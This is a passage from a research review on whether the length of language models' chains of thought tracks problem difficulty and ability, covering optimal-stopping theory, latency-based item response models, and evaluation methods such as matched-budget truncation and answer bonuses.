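The experiment shows that a good match between length and difficulty on familiar problems is not evidence of a stopping rule. This model showed such a match even though it was not penalized for taking longer and had no reason to estimate difficulty. The match that de Varda and colleagues found between reasoning length and human times could have arisen in the same way, as Vankov and colleagues suggested.

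### Successes and failures on the same problem

Wang reanalysed the data of de Varda and colleagues to see when people and models persist on the same problem. The main comparison uses 400 visual puzzles from the ARC family, with 4,091 attempts by people and 1,637 by six open reasoning models from 2025. A regression predicts the logarithm of an attempt's duration from whether it succeeded, with a separate baseline for each puzzle. Duration is measured in seconds for people and in reasoning tokens for models, so only relative differences within each group are meaningful.

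When people and models were fitted separately, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failures on the same puzzle, while models' failures were about 31% longer than their successes. In a joint fit, the effect of success on duration was 0.66 log units lower for models than for people (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.81), so the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models. On a second task, which asks for intuitive judgements about short scenarios, the difference was 0.41 log units in the same direction, though the human effect alone could have been due to chance.

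The third task, relational reasoning, gave a mixed result. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failures for both groups. In the joint analysis, the models' failures were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few attempts can strongly affect the result.

The joint analysis also assumes that when a puzzle takes people longer, models' chains lengthen in the same proportion. On the visual puzzles, where Wang estimated this separately, duration changed more than twice as steeply with success rate among models as among people. If the same is true of relational reasoning, the joint analysis would remove too little of the effect of difficulty from the models' lengths, because the human data vastly outnumber the model runs. The remaining effect would look like a tendency for models to write more when they fail. The result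 on visual puzzles is safer because it has the same direction in both analyses.

Neither people nor reasoning models behave like the solver in the symmetric two-answer model, whose successes and failures take equally long. The search model, in which a solver looks for a solution and eventually quits, predicts longer failures, so it fits the reasoning models better. It can also produce the pattern seen in people if they differ in patience, though it seems at first not to fit them.

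Suppose each person finds solutions at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time, and that half the people quit after 2 units and half after 60. The impatient half nearly always fail quickly, while the patient half usually succeed after a fairly long search. Across everyone, successes take 15.4 units on average and failures take 5.0, even though each person's failures last longer than their successes.

Records of people's actions on the visual puzzles offer some support for this reading. People made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter, so some gave up early and others worked hard without success. Adjusting for the number of changes roughly halved the difference in duration between successes and failures.

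The data cannot show how an individual solver decides when to stop, because they include only one run per model on each puzzle and do not identify which person made which attempt. Hassid and colleagues provide better evidence for models because they sampled repeated attempts.

Checking whether failed chains are longer is a weak test of optimal stopping. A model that stops when further thinking is unlikely to help may write more when it fails, but so may a model that gets lost and keeps writing. Wang found that failed chains on the visual puzzles contained more expressions of doubt than successful ones of the same length, and that failed chains on relational reasoning contained more repetition. Even DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, wrote more when it was wrong on relational reasoning. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing whether the extra text had a reasonable chance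 of helping.

### Where more thinking helps

Wang expresses the condition for continuing as a comparison of one more step with its price:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\right] > \kappa$$

Here $s_t$ is the solver's state after $t$ steps, $V$ is the expected reward for answering immediately, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for each step. The left-hand side is small when the solver is nearly certain and also when it is making no progress.

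In *To Think or Not to Think*, accuracy clearly varied with length only on "partially solvable" questions, those that Qwen3 models solve more than 25% and at most 75% of the time. This is partly because accuracy has little room to vary on a question that a model solves 95% of the time. The comparison also uses the lengths the models happened to write, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change if they wrote more or less.

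In a more direct test from the same study, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a penalty on length and then wrote less on questions of every difficulty. Accuracy hardly changed on the questions it had rarely solved, dropped only slightly on the easiest, and rose on many of those it had solved between 25% and 50% of the time. So the original model had been writing a good deal of text on its hardest questions without improving its accuracy. A model that stopped optimally would have cut that text first, yet Hassid and colleagues found that models usually write more on questions they solve less often.

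Training can tie length more closely to results. *To Think or Not to Think* proposes a method that samples several attempts at each question and checks whether the shorter or the longer half was more accurate. It then rewards shorter or longer attempts, whichever did better, and ignores length if the halves tie. With this method, Qwen3-4B wrote up to 37% fewer tokens than before, and its accuracy on a 2026 competition was up to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO.

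Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, look for the point in individual chains where thinking stops being useful. Models often state an answer and then reconsider it, so one can check whether reconsidering made it better or worse. In some chains the model reaches the right answer, carries on and ends with a wrong one. Ordinary GRPO penalises every token in such a chain, including the tokens that led to the right answer.

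Lee, Dai and colleagues instead reward stretches of reasoning that lead towards a right answer and penalise those that lead away from one. Adding this to Dr. GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%. They describe the resulting reasoning as longer but more productive, so stopping at a better point does not always mean a shorter chain.

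The best way to measure the value of further thinking would be to control how long the model thinks. Wang proposes giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly assigned token budgets, and asking for an answer whenever the budget runs out. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, long failures may be an unavoidable result of a good policy for deciding when to stop. If accuracy levels off before the model would have stopped on its own, the policy is making those failures longer than they need to be.

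### A test of resource rationality

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, argue that models limit their thinking even when nothing penalises them for thinking longer. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles, each with 3 to 16 candidate variables and a table of trials. Exactly two of the variables determine the outcome through a known logical rule, and the model has to find them. It can test every pair in turn, or go through the trials one by one and eliminate the pairs that don't fit.

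With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs, and with more variables they moved towards elimination. The shift was weaker when the rule was "exactly one of the two" or its opposite, where a single trial rules out fewer pairs. Under these rules, Qwen models hardly used elimination. Hu, Roshan and Varma take this pattern as compelling evidence that resource rationality, the efficient use of limited thinking capacity, emerges without being rewarded.

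The models seem to choose their method sensibly, but that is different from deciding when to stop. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 to 120 over the range of puzzles, while the length of DeepSeek-R1's responses grew only in proportion to the number of variables. The reasoning models solved nearly all the puzzles, so giving up would not have been worthwhile on any of them. Choosing elimination for large puzzles also makes a right answer more likely, which would be enough for training to favour it even if using more tokens had no downside.

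One result suggests that models don't stop when further thinking would no longer help. Most puzzles included up to five more trials than a solver needs to identify the pair. A solver trying to save effort could ignore the extra trials, but responses grew steadily longer with the number of trials. This may be partly because puzzles with more trials also tended to have more variables. The study mentions another explanation for the long responses, which is that models write down intermediate results because they otherwise have trouble keeping track of them.

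### Questions that have no answer

The clearest case where more thinking cannot help is a question that lacks the information needed to answer it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to compare people with models. Some were school mathematics problems with one number removed, and others came from a collection of tasks where the right response is to decline or ask for clarification.

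The 83 people in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models from six families wrote at least as much on the unanswerable ones, and probably more, even though the prompt told them to stop as soon as possible if information was missing. They usually mentioned the missing information within roughly the first quarter of the chain, so they had detected that the question was unanswerable but kept writing. Versions of the same models without reasoning training showed no clear difference in length between the two kinds of question.

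Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues then retrained four small reasoning models with three different rewards. The first counted only whether the model answered or declined correctly. The second also charged 0.0001 per token above a minimum length, so that 1,000 extra tokens cost a tenth of the reward for a correct response. The third, their own proposal, was

$$0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the chain and $k$ is the first sentence that mentions the missing information. It charges for the share of the chain that follows the discovery.

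| Training | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Tokens on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Correctness and a price per token | 243 | 275 |
| Correctness and a charge for text after the discovery | 591 | 689 |

Models trained for correctness alone still wrote more on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones. Under both rewards that penalised length, they wrote less on the unanswerable ones. The proposed reward almost guarantees this result because it penalises text written after the model finds the gap. The flat penalty per token is more informative because it treats both kinds of question alike, and the models still learned to shorten their text more on the unanswerable ones. Of all the experiments here, this comes closest to the theory's prediction that a solver penalised for thinking will think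 less where thinking cannot help.

All three rewards made the models better at declining to answer, by 17.5 percentage points on average, so the improvement does not depend on penalizing length. But accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 9 points under the flat length penalty, 3 under the proposed reward and 2 under the reward for correctness alone. A flat penalty large enough to cut length by three quarters evidently also cut some useful reasoning, as the theory predicts.

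Even after this training, the number of tokens the models used did not closely match how much thinking could help. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the task as very important and asked for detailed reasoning. Higher stakes justify more thought only where it might change the answer, but with this prompt the models trained with the proposed reward added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions and only 134 on answerable ones. They may have used some of the extra tokens to check that the information was missing, and added others because the prompt asked for detail.

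## Can reasoning length measure a model's ability?

When many models answer the same questions, an evaluator can use the length of their reasoning to compare the models as well as the questions. Educational testers gained a similar option when exams moved to computers, which can record how long each person spends on each question.

### A joint model of accuracy and time

*A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2007) adds response times to item response theory, which by itself uses only right and wrong answers. It gives each person a speed as well as an ability, and a second level of the model describes how the two vary together across people. The correlation between them is estimated from the data, so abler people may turn out to be faster or slower.

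The basic model assumes that each person works at one steady speed. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, 2024) describes an extension by Fox and Marianti in which speed can change during a test. Fatigue can't affect a language model that receives each question in a separate conversation, but how much it writes compared with other models may still depend on how hard the question is.

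Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, apply the framework to language models, with the length of the chain of thought in place of time. For model $i$ and question $j$, the probability of a right answer is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi(a_j\theta_i + b_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $a_j$ the question's discrimination, as in the earlier formula, but $b_j$ is lower for harder questions. $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so with $a_j = 1$ and $b_j = 0$, a model of average ability has a 50% chance and a model one standard deviation above it has 84%.

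The logarithm of the length $T_{ij}$ follows a normal distribution:

$$\log T_{ij} \sim N(\omega_j - \varphi_j\tau_i,\ \lambda_j)$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the question's typical log length, $\tau_i$ is the model's "speed", $\varphi_j$ is how strongly speed affects length on that question, and $\lambda_j$ is the remaining variance. If $\omega_j = 8$ and $\varphi_j = 1$, a model of average speed typically writes about 3,000 tokens, and a model one standard deviation slower typically writes about 8,100.

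Ability and speed both have mean 0 and variance 1 across models. A single number, their correlation $\rho$, connects the two equations. If $\rho$ is negative, more able models tend to be slower, which here means they write longer chains of thought.

### How much length can add

Suppose an evaluator knows a model's speed exactly. Before any answers come in, the best estimate of its ability is $\rho\tau_i$, with variance $1-\rho^2$ instead of 1. Xu and colleagues show that on a long test the precision of the ability estimate (1 divided by its variance) is approximately

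$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} + \sum_j I_j$$

where $I_j$ is the information from the answer to question $j$. If $a_j = 1$ and the model has a 50% chance, $I_j$ is about 0.64.

The formula limits how much length can contribute. The table below follows from the two equations, with $a_j = \varphi_j = 1$. Its last column shows how many more questions the model would have to answer correctly, among those it solves half the time, to raise its estimated ability as much as doubling the length of every chain would.

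| Correlation between ability and speed | Information from length, in questions | Value of doubling every length, in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| −0.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| −0.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 |

With a correlation of −0.8, reasoning length provides about as much information about a model's ability as three well-chosen questions, however many questions the test has. That would help on a 30-question competition paper where most questions are far too hard for the models taking it, but hardly at all on a test with hundreds of suitable questions. In simulations, Xu and colleagues also find that the advantage over ordinary item response theory shrinks as they add questions.

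### Better predictions and steadier estimates

Xu and colleagues tested over 80 open models, mostly with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 mathematics questions. Of these, 500 came from MATH-500, 40 from the 2023 AMC competition and 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They gave each model two prompts, one with a worked example and one without, and counted each model and prompt pair as a separate entry. After they removed entries with no right answers, 138 remained.

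Ability and speed were strongly negatively correlated on all four benchmarks, so more able models tended to write more. The correlation was weakest on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, and grew stronger on the harder ones.

To test whether length improves prediction, they combined the three competition sets, estimated each model's ability from 80 of the 100 questions, and predicted its answers to the other 20. The mean absolute error was 0.183 with length and 0.269 without it, and including length reduced the error in all five ways of dividing the questions. This is the best evidence that length carries information about a model beyond its right and wrong answers.

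The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because overconfident forecasts can lower the mean absolute error. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. Some of the improvement could therefore come from more extreme forecasts. A score that is best on average when the forecast equals the true probability, such as squared error, would show how much.

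They also divided MATH-500 into five sets of 100 questions and estimated every model's ability on each. The variance of these estimates, summed over all entries, was 14% lower with length (2.01) than without (2.34). Both figures are small, though, and correspond to typical deviations of about 0.12 and 0.13 on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

Steadier estimates are not necessarily more accurate. A wordy model is wordy in all five sets, so adding the length of its reasoning to the calculation pulls its five estimates towards the same value. Any other stable property, such as the model's number of parameters, could do the same. The test of how many questions an estimate needs has a similar weakness, because Xu and colleagues treat the estimate from all 100 questions as correct.

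Length did not help in every comparison. They also checked how closely the question parameters estimated from a subset of models matched those from the full collection:

| Number of models | Error in $a$ without length | Error in $a$ with length | Error in $b$ without length | Error in $b$ with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.82 | 3.85 | 18.58 | 2.32 |
| 75 | 5.51 | 5.67 | 2.76 | 3.02 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
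| 125 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

With 50 models, the estimates without length are useless. If every able model solves a question and every weak one fails it, the best-fitting $a_j$ is infinite. Including length helps to prevent this, but a mild statistical penalty on extreme values could too. With 75 models, the estimates with length are slightly worse than those without it, and also worse than the estimates with length from 50 models, so the results evidently depend heavily on which models happen to be chosen.

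### Abler or more patient?

The fitted relationship has the same direction on every question. If $\rho = -0.8$ and $\varphi_j = 1$, a model one standard deviation higher in ability than another typically writes 2.2 times as much, whether the question is easy or hard. Under optimal stopping, by contrast, more able solvers take longer on hard problems and less time on easy ones.

The equations allow such a reversal. Generally slow models would write less on a question with a negative $\varphi_j$, so $\varphi_j$ could be negative for easy questions and positive for hard ones. But every $\varphi_j$ that Xu and colleagues estimated was positive. Even on the easiest MATH-500 questions, the fitted trend is for more capable models to write more.

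Optimal stopping can produce this pattern if models differ in how much they lose by writing another token. The solver's stopping threshold depends only on the ratio of $k$, the squared signal-to-noise ratio, to the time penalty $c$. Halving $c$ therefore changes accuracy as much as doubling ability does, but it has a very different effect on the time taken. The last row of the table adds this case to the earlier comparison of two solvers.

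| Solver | Hard problem: accuracy | Hard problem: mean time | Easy problem: accuracy | Easy problem: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 5.9 | 96% | 9.7 |
| Twice the ability | 72% | 10.1 | 98% | 6.3 |
| Half the cost of time | 72% | 20.2 | 98% | 12.7 |

A more patient solver is slower and more accurate on both problems. The models in the collection probably differ greatly in patience, since some, such as Llama 2, had no special training to reason at length, while others, such as QwQ-32B, are reasoning models. The negative correlation may largely reflect which models were trained to reason at length. Testing this would require estimating the correlation among reasoning models alone.

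In the theory, when two solvers are equally accurate on the same problems, the one that takes longer has lower ability. The fitted model instead gives the slower solver a higher ability estimate. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "ability". Whether a model's accuracy comes from skill or from longer reasoning doesn't matter to an evaluator who wants to predict how often the model will be right, but it does matter to one who wants to know how much the model can do with a given number of tokens.

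Two of the results resemble the theory's prediction. First, the correlation is weaker on MATH-500, which could happen if some able models are past the point where more ability means longer chains. Second, the estimated speed of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 falls sharply from the easier benchmarks to the harder ones. Xu and colleagues estimate speed relative to the other models on each benchmark, so this model's chains must have lengthened more than those of most other models. They remark that some of the best models can solve simple problems with less computation.

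### Shorter chains on the hardest benchmark

The typical length of a chain of thought rises with the difficulty of the benchmark, except on the 2025 AIME, where it falls. Xu and colleagues suggest that this benchmark is too hard for most of the models, some of which fail to produce a valid chain of thought and give a short wrong answer.

This looks like the falling side of the inverse-U, but a model that can't produce a valid chain may have failed to follow the instructions, rather than stopped early because more reasoning seemed unlikely to help.

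The measure of typical length, $\omega_j/\varphi_j$, also complicates the comparison because it falls if questions become more sensitive to speed, even when the chains stay the same length. With $\omega_j = 8$, for instance, raising $\varphi_j$ from 0.8 to 1 lowers the measure from 10 to 8. Xu and colleagues found no clear trend in $\varphi_j$ across benchmarks, so this is less likely to explain the whole dip.

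The limit of 10,240 tokens probably affected the results on the harder sets too. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens on the 2025 AIME, so many of its chains probably reached the limit. A chain cut off there is recorded as shorter than it would have been and usually counts as wrong, so a model that reasons at length can seem to need fewer tokens and have less ability than it does. Xu and colleagues call the limit generous because written solutions to MATH problems rarely exceed 1,000 tokens, but reasoning models often write far more than a human solution contains.

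### The same question at 25 times the length

In Xu and colleagues' model, any factor that multiplies all of a reasoning model's lengths by a constant counts as a difference in speed. Such factors can be very large. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices of eight commercial reasoning models with their actual costs on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of comparisons, the model with the lower price per token cost more in total, mainly because it used more reasoning tokens.

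On one AIME problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both gave the right answer by a similar method. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at high effort, so a low effort setting can't explain its short chain. Different settings make other comparisons in the study harder to interpret, since GPT-5 Mini ran at medium effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with extended thinking turned off.

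Some of the variation is due to chance. When Chen and colleagues ran three of the models six times on each AIME problem, the longest run had on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times as many. Averaging over many questions removes most of this noise, but not differences in style.

In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens on a simple AIME problem about apple trees, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. The OpenAI model wrote in clipped phrases with little formatting and checked its result fewer times.

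Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, matter much less. Xu and colleagues counted each model's tokens with that model's own tokenizer. For the open models that Nous Research examined, a token averaged between 3 and 3.4 characters, so token counts for the same text would differ by about 13% at most.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle, because many commercial models show only a summary of their chain of thought and an evaluator has to rely on the company's token count. Nous Research found many of these counts unreliable. Some covered only the summary, and others exceeded the total length of the response. Nous Research therefore used the number of tokens billed for the reasoning and answer together.

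Which of two models writes more can also depend on the kind of task. Dividing the bills in Chen and colleagues' study by the price of output gives a rough token count. By this estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote over five times as much as Gemini 3 Flash on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only about an eighth as much on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects. A single level of wordiness for each model can't describe both results, so a ranking that used length would depend on which tasks the evaluator included.

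The relationship between length and ability may differ between groups of developers. Nous Research reports that newer versions of closed models used fewer tokens than older ones, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen models used more. If the newer versions were more capable in both groups, length would increase with ability among the open models and decrease among the closed ones. Xu and colleagues tested only open models. Even within one family, the more capable model may write far less, as happened with the two Qwen models in *OckBench*.

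Stanford AIMS Lab points out that an AI agent's measured ability depends partly on the software around the model, which controls how the model searches, uses tools and recovers from errors. This software can also affect how much the model writes, for example by making it start again after an error.

### Credit for writing more

Xu and colleagues stress that their equation for correct answers is the same as in ordinary item response theory and that length does not directly change the definition of ability. Length is additional evidence of ability, and its weight depends on how strongly the two are correlated in the data. This is reasonable for predicting the results of a model picked at random from a similar collection.

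Ranking is different, because a model can lose its place to one that answered fewer questions correctly. On the 2025 AIME, with the prompt that had no worked example, three Qwen models had these results:

| Model | Right answers out of 30 | Average length (tokens) | Order without length | Order with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
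| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the change at the top of the ranking to the Instruct model's longer reasoning. But length alone doesn't determine the ranking, since Qwen3-32B wrote 41% more than the Instruct model for the same number of right answers and still came last. The ranking also depends on which questions a model solves and how much it writes on each.

Still, a developer could exploit the link between length and ability. With a correlation of −0.8, doubling the length of every chain would raise the ability estimate in the earlier example about as much as one more right answer, even if the added text were useless. The developer could lengthen the chains by training the model to restate each step or repeat its checks in new words. Xu and colleagues mildly penalized repeated text because some models otherwise repeated themselves up to the token limit,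 but rewording would largely avoid that penalty. A tokenizer that split text into pieces a third as long would also triple the token count without changing the text. When the reasoning is hidden, outsiders have to rely on the developer's count.

Adding text is safest on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, because it can't make a right answer wrong. The method assumes that once a model's ability and speed are known, the length of a particular answer is unrelated to whether it is right, so a long wrong chain counts as evidence of ability just as a long right one does. This assumption conflicts with Hassid and colleagues' results, in which longer attempts at the same question were more often wrong.

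Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length on challenging questions and still get the answer wrong. They suggest that future versions could use separate length distributions for right and wrong answers. This would reduce the credit for long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, but it would not stop a developer from padding the reasoning behind right answers.

If many developers padded their models' chains of thought, weak models' chains would become as long as strong models' chains. The correlation between length and ability would then shrink, and length would lose its weight in the measure. But one developer's model would hardly change a correlation estimated from over a hundred others, so each developer would still have a reason to pad.

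Using reasoning length to measure ability would be most tempting on benchmarks that most models have nearly mastered. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that questions almost every model passes do little to tell models apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that length could separate models that solve exactly the same questions, in which case length alone could determine their ranking, but they have not yet tested this on a nearly mastered benchmark. According to optimal stopping, a more able solver should take less time on questions this easy, so a correlation between length and ability learned from harder questions could rank the models backwards.

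Success rates over repeated attempts are another way to get more information from each question. *Item Response Scaling Laws* extends item response theory to use these rates instead of a single right or wrong answer, and tests this on 12 models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts at each. Repeated attempts take more compute than counting the tokens in one, but filler text can't raise a success rate unless it helps the model find the answer.

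## How can an evaluator use length without misreading it?

If an evaluator can grade many runs of a model on every item, the success rate already measures how hard each item is for that model, and length adds little. Length is useful when the model solves several items every time, so their success rates are the same, or when grading every run costs too much.

### When lengths are comparable

An evaluator can use length to rank items by difficulty only if the lengths come from one model, with the same prompt, effort setting and token limit, on tasks of one kind. Changing any of these can change the length even if the difficulty stays the same. The model also has to solve the items at least some of the time and stop on its own, so length is a poor guide to the difficulty of unsolved research problems.

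One run per item is rarely enough to compare the lengths of two items' chains. In the experiments by Hassid and colleagues, the longest of 20 chains for a question was about three times as long as the shortest. If the natural logarithms of the lengths follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 0.29. With one run of each item, one chain must therefore be more than twice as long as the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ten runs of each item reduce the required difference in typical length to about 30%.

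### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs one model ten times on each of seven mathematics problems, with a limit of 20,000 tokens. The results below are invented, and the rows are sorted by length.

| Problem | Median length (tokens) | Runs cut off | Runs giving the most common answer | Right runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2,800 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3,000 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
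| D | 3,200 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| E | 6,000 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| F | 11,000 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| G | at least 20,000 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The evaluator should check for truncated runs first. Seven of the ten runs on problem G reached the limit, so its median length is unknown, and averaging only the three finished runs could understate its typical length. The evaluator can exclude G or rerun it with a higher limit.

Ranking problems by length misplaces Problem B most clearly. It ranks as the second easiest, yet the model solves it only once in ten attempts. An evaluator can correct this without an answer key by checking whether the runs agree. Short chains that end in scattered answers suggest that the model stopped without settling the question, so B belongs on the falling side of the curve.

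Agreement between runs doesn't help with problem D, where nine runs give the same wrong answer. D looks just like C until someone checks the answers, but checking two runs is enough. If the model solved D 90% of the time, both runs would be wrong only 1% of the time. A problem that the model solves 60% of the time would fail the same check about one time in six, so the evaluator should grade more runs of any problem that fails.

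That leaves A, C, E and F, which the evaluator can rank by length. The order agrees with the success rates where these differ, and it also separates A from C, which tie at ten out of ten. Problems B, D and G are harder than F for this model, but their order is unknown because ten runs are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 10%.

The ranking of A and C may reflect what people find hard more than what the model finds hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty estimated from students' results. At every effort setting, GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on the problems that students found harder, even when it could solve them. The researchers conclude that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own risk of failure. Their data support a link to human difficulty better than they rule out a link to the model's risk of failure, because chains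 also got longer as the model's success rate fell.

An evaluator should state which kind of difficulty the ranking is meant to capture, because even careful estimates from graded runs can differ from human labels. Gjølbye and colleagues estimated difficulty from repeated runs of 32 models, and their estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the official levels of MATH problems and 0.55 with the ratings of programming-contest problems.

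### Stopping two runs at the same point

A model may write a shorter chain because it needed less reasoning or simply because it stopped sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separated these possibilities in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* by comparing pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. If a run was still going at that point, they ended its reasoning there and took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability. They used 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro.

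They first gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that announced a token limit and asked for concise reasoning. Its typical chain became 12% to 17% shorter, but accuracy at matched limits changed by only −0.9 to +2.0 percentage points. The announced number had almost no effect. When it rose from 512 to 16,384, the median chain on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

Asking the model to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer worked better. On MMLU-Pro, this instruction raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of the gain came from finishing earlier, since the share of runs that had finished with a right answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs where neither run had finished, so the instruction improved the unfinished reasoning too. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

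Carlon and colleagues compared completed low- or medium-effort runs of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b with high-effort runs stopped at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. When all runs were stopped at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions. The accuracy gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that lower effort produces better reasoning, and high effort could still be more accurate if the model was allowed to finish.

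They recommend that evaluators report four measures separately:

- the share of runs that finish with a right answer before the deadline
- the accuracy of answers obtained by stopping a run
- the difference in accuracy between runs that are both unfinished
- the probability that the model assigns to the right answer

The last of these can reveal confident mistakes. The model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 20.9% to 36.0% of the completed lower-effort runs, depending on the comparison, but in only 0.2% to 11.7% of the matched high-effort runs.

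With an answer key, an evaluator could use the same method to estimate how many tokens an item needs, rather than how many the model writes. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, which was almost the same as with complete chains. For a single item, accuracy that rises only after many tokens would indicate a long but solvable problem, while accuracy that stays low would indicate a problem beyond the model's ability.

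Such a curve has to include the runs that have finished. By 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA Diamond were still going, and these were a biased sample of unusually long runs. The main experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and two model families, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other tasks.

### A bonus for one answer

Gonçalves's payoff method needs neither an answer key nor response times. On a problem with two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, the evaluator offers a small bonus for choosing $b$, whether or not it is right. His Theorem 2 shows that the bonus changes choices more on harder problems.

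Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the bonus is $\beta$. A solver who believes answer $a$ is right with probability $p$ expects to earn $p$ by choosing $a$ and $1-p+\beta$ by choosing $b$. These are equal when $p = (1+\beta)/2$, so with a bonus of 0.1, the solver should choose $a$ only if $a$ is more than 55% likely to be right.

The solver still thinks until its confidence reaches one of two thresholds, but it now requires more evidence for $a$ and less for $b$. On the hardest of the five problems used earlier, the thresholds move from log-odds of ±0.5 to about +0.7 for $a$ and −0.3 for $b$, which makes $b$ much easier to reach. On the easiest problem, both thresholds move by about 0.1 from ±4, which hardly matters because the solver is nearly certain of its answer at either threshold.

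If the thresholds are at $\pm L$ without a bonus, Gonçalves's equations imply that a small bonus raises the probability of choosing $b$ by about

$$\beta\,\frac{L+\sinh L}{2\sinh^2 L}$$

This falls steadily as $L$ rises, and $L$ is higher on easier problems. In this approximation, the effect is the same whichever answer is right, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which one is. The table applies the theory to the five problems, with a time penalty of 0.01 and a bonus of 0.1.

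| $k$ (low means hard) | Mean time without the bonus | Rise in the share choosing $b$ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 6.0 | 19 |
| 0.022 | 10.6 | 8 |
| 0.050 | 13.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.130 | 10.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.313 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

The hardest and easiest problems take about equally long, but the bonus has nearly a hundred times as much effect on the hardest. Detecting the effect would require about 50 runs with the bonus and 50 without on the hardest problem, but tens of thousands on the easiest. The method therefore works best on hard problems, where length is most ambiguous. It could not rank nearly hopeless problems against one another, because the solver would take the bonus on each without thinking at all.

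In the 2026 version of his paper, Gonçalves adds that a bonus also affects less able solvers more. An evaluator should therefore compare the same model on different problems, or different models on the same problem.

No one appears to have published a test of this method on language models, and it is unclear how to give a model a suitable incentive. A prompt could promise money, but the promise would need to favour one answer over another. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) includes prompts that offer a tip of $1 to $1,000 for "a perfect response", which would not do this because it rewards quality in general.

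An evaluator could instead offer the model an extra point for choosing $b$. But the model has no use for the point, so it might ignore the offer, follow it as an instruction, or treat it as a hint that $b$ is right. A hint would probably also have the most effect where the model was undecided, so the responses might still help rank items, though they would measure how easily a suggestion changes the model's answer rather than how the model weighs a bonus against being right.

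Reinforcement learning provides a more real incentive, because it changes the model in ways that earn more reward. But GRPO, a common method, would cancel the bonus if the reward depended only on correctness and the bonus. If $a$ is right, the two answers earn 1 and $\beta$, and if $b$ is right, they earn 0 and $1+\beta$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, so as long as $\beta$ is below 1, the training signal is exactly the same as it would be without the bonus.

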